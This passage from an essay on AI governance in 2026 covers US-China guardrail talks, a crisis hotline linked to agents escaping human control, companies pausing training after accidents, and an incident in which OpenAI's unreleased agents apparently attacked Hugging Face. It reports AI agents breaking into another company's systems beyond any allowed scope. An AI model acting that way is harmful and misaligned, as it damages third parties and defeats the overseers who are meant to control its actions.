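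Capability still mattered. Trump and Xi had discussed AI guardrails in May, after the Mythos announcement but before the attack on Hugging Face. In June a senior Chinese official said that China would explore cooperation on overseeing AI. The accidents seem to have given these discussions a practical purpose. A few days before the September agreement, 星島日報's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), a Chinese-language newspaper report, linked the planned hotline to dangers such as agents that escape human control. Capability and accidents are also hard to separate as causes, because a weak model could not have broken into Hugging Face.

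After an accident, usually only the company that had it paused. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in late September, the same week Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. A pause like this can narrow the gap between competitors, which by Bostrom's argument makes the next pause harder for each of them.

Unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face, so keeping a model from the public did not prevent the harm. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The public learned of the attack because the victim was another company, which noticed it and disclosed it. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI could have kept quiet for longer, and there might have been much less alarm.
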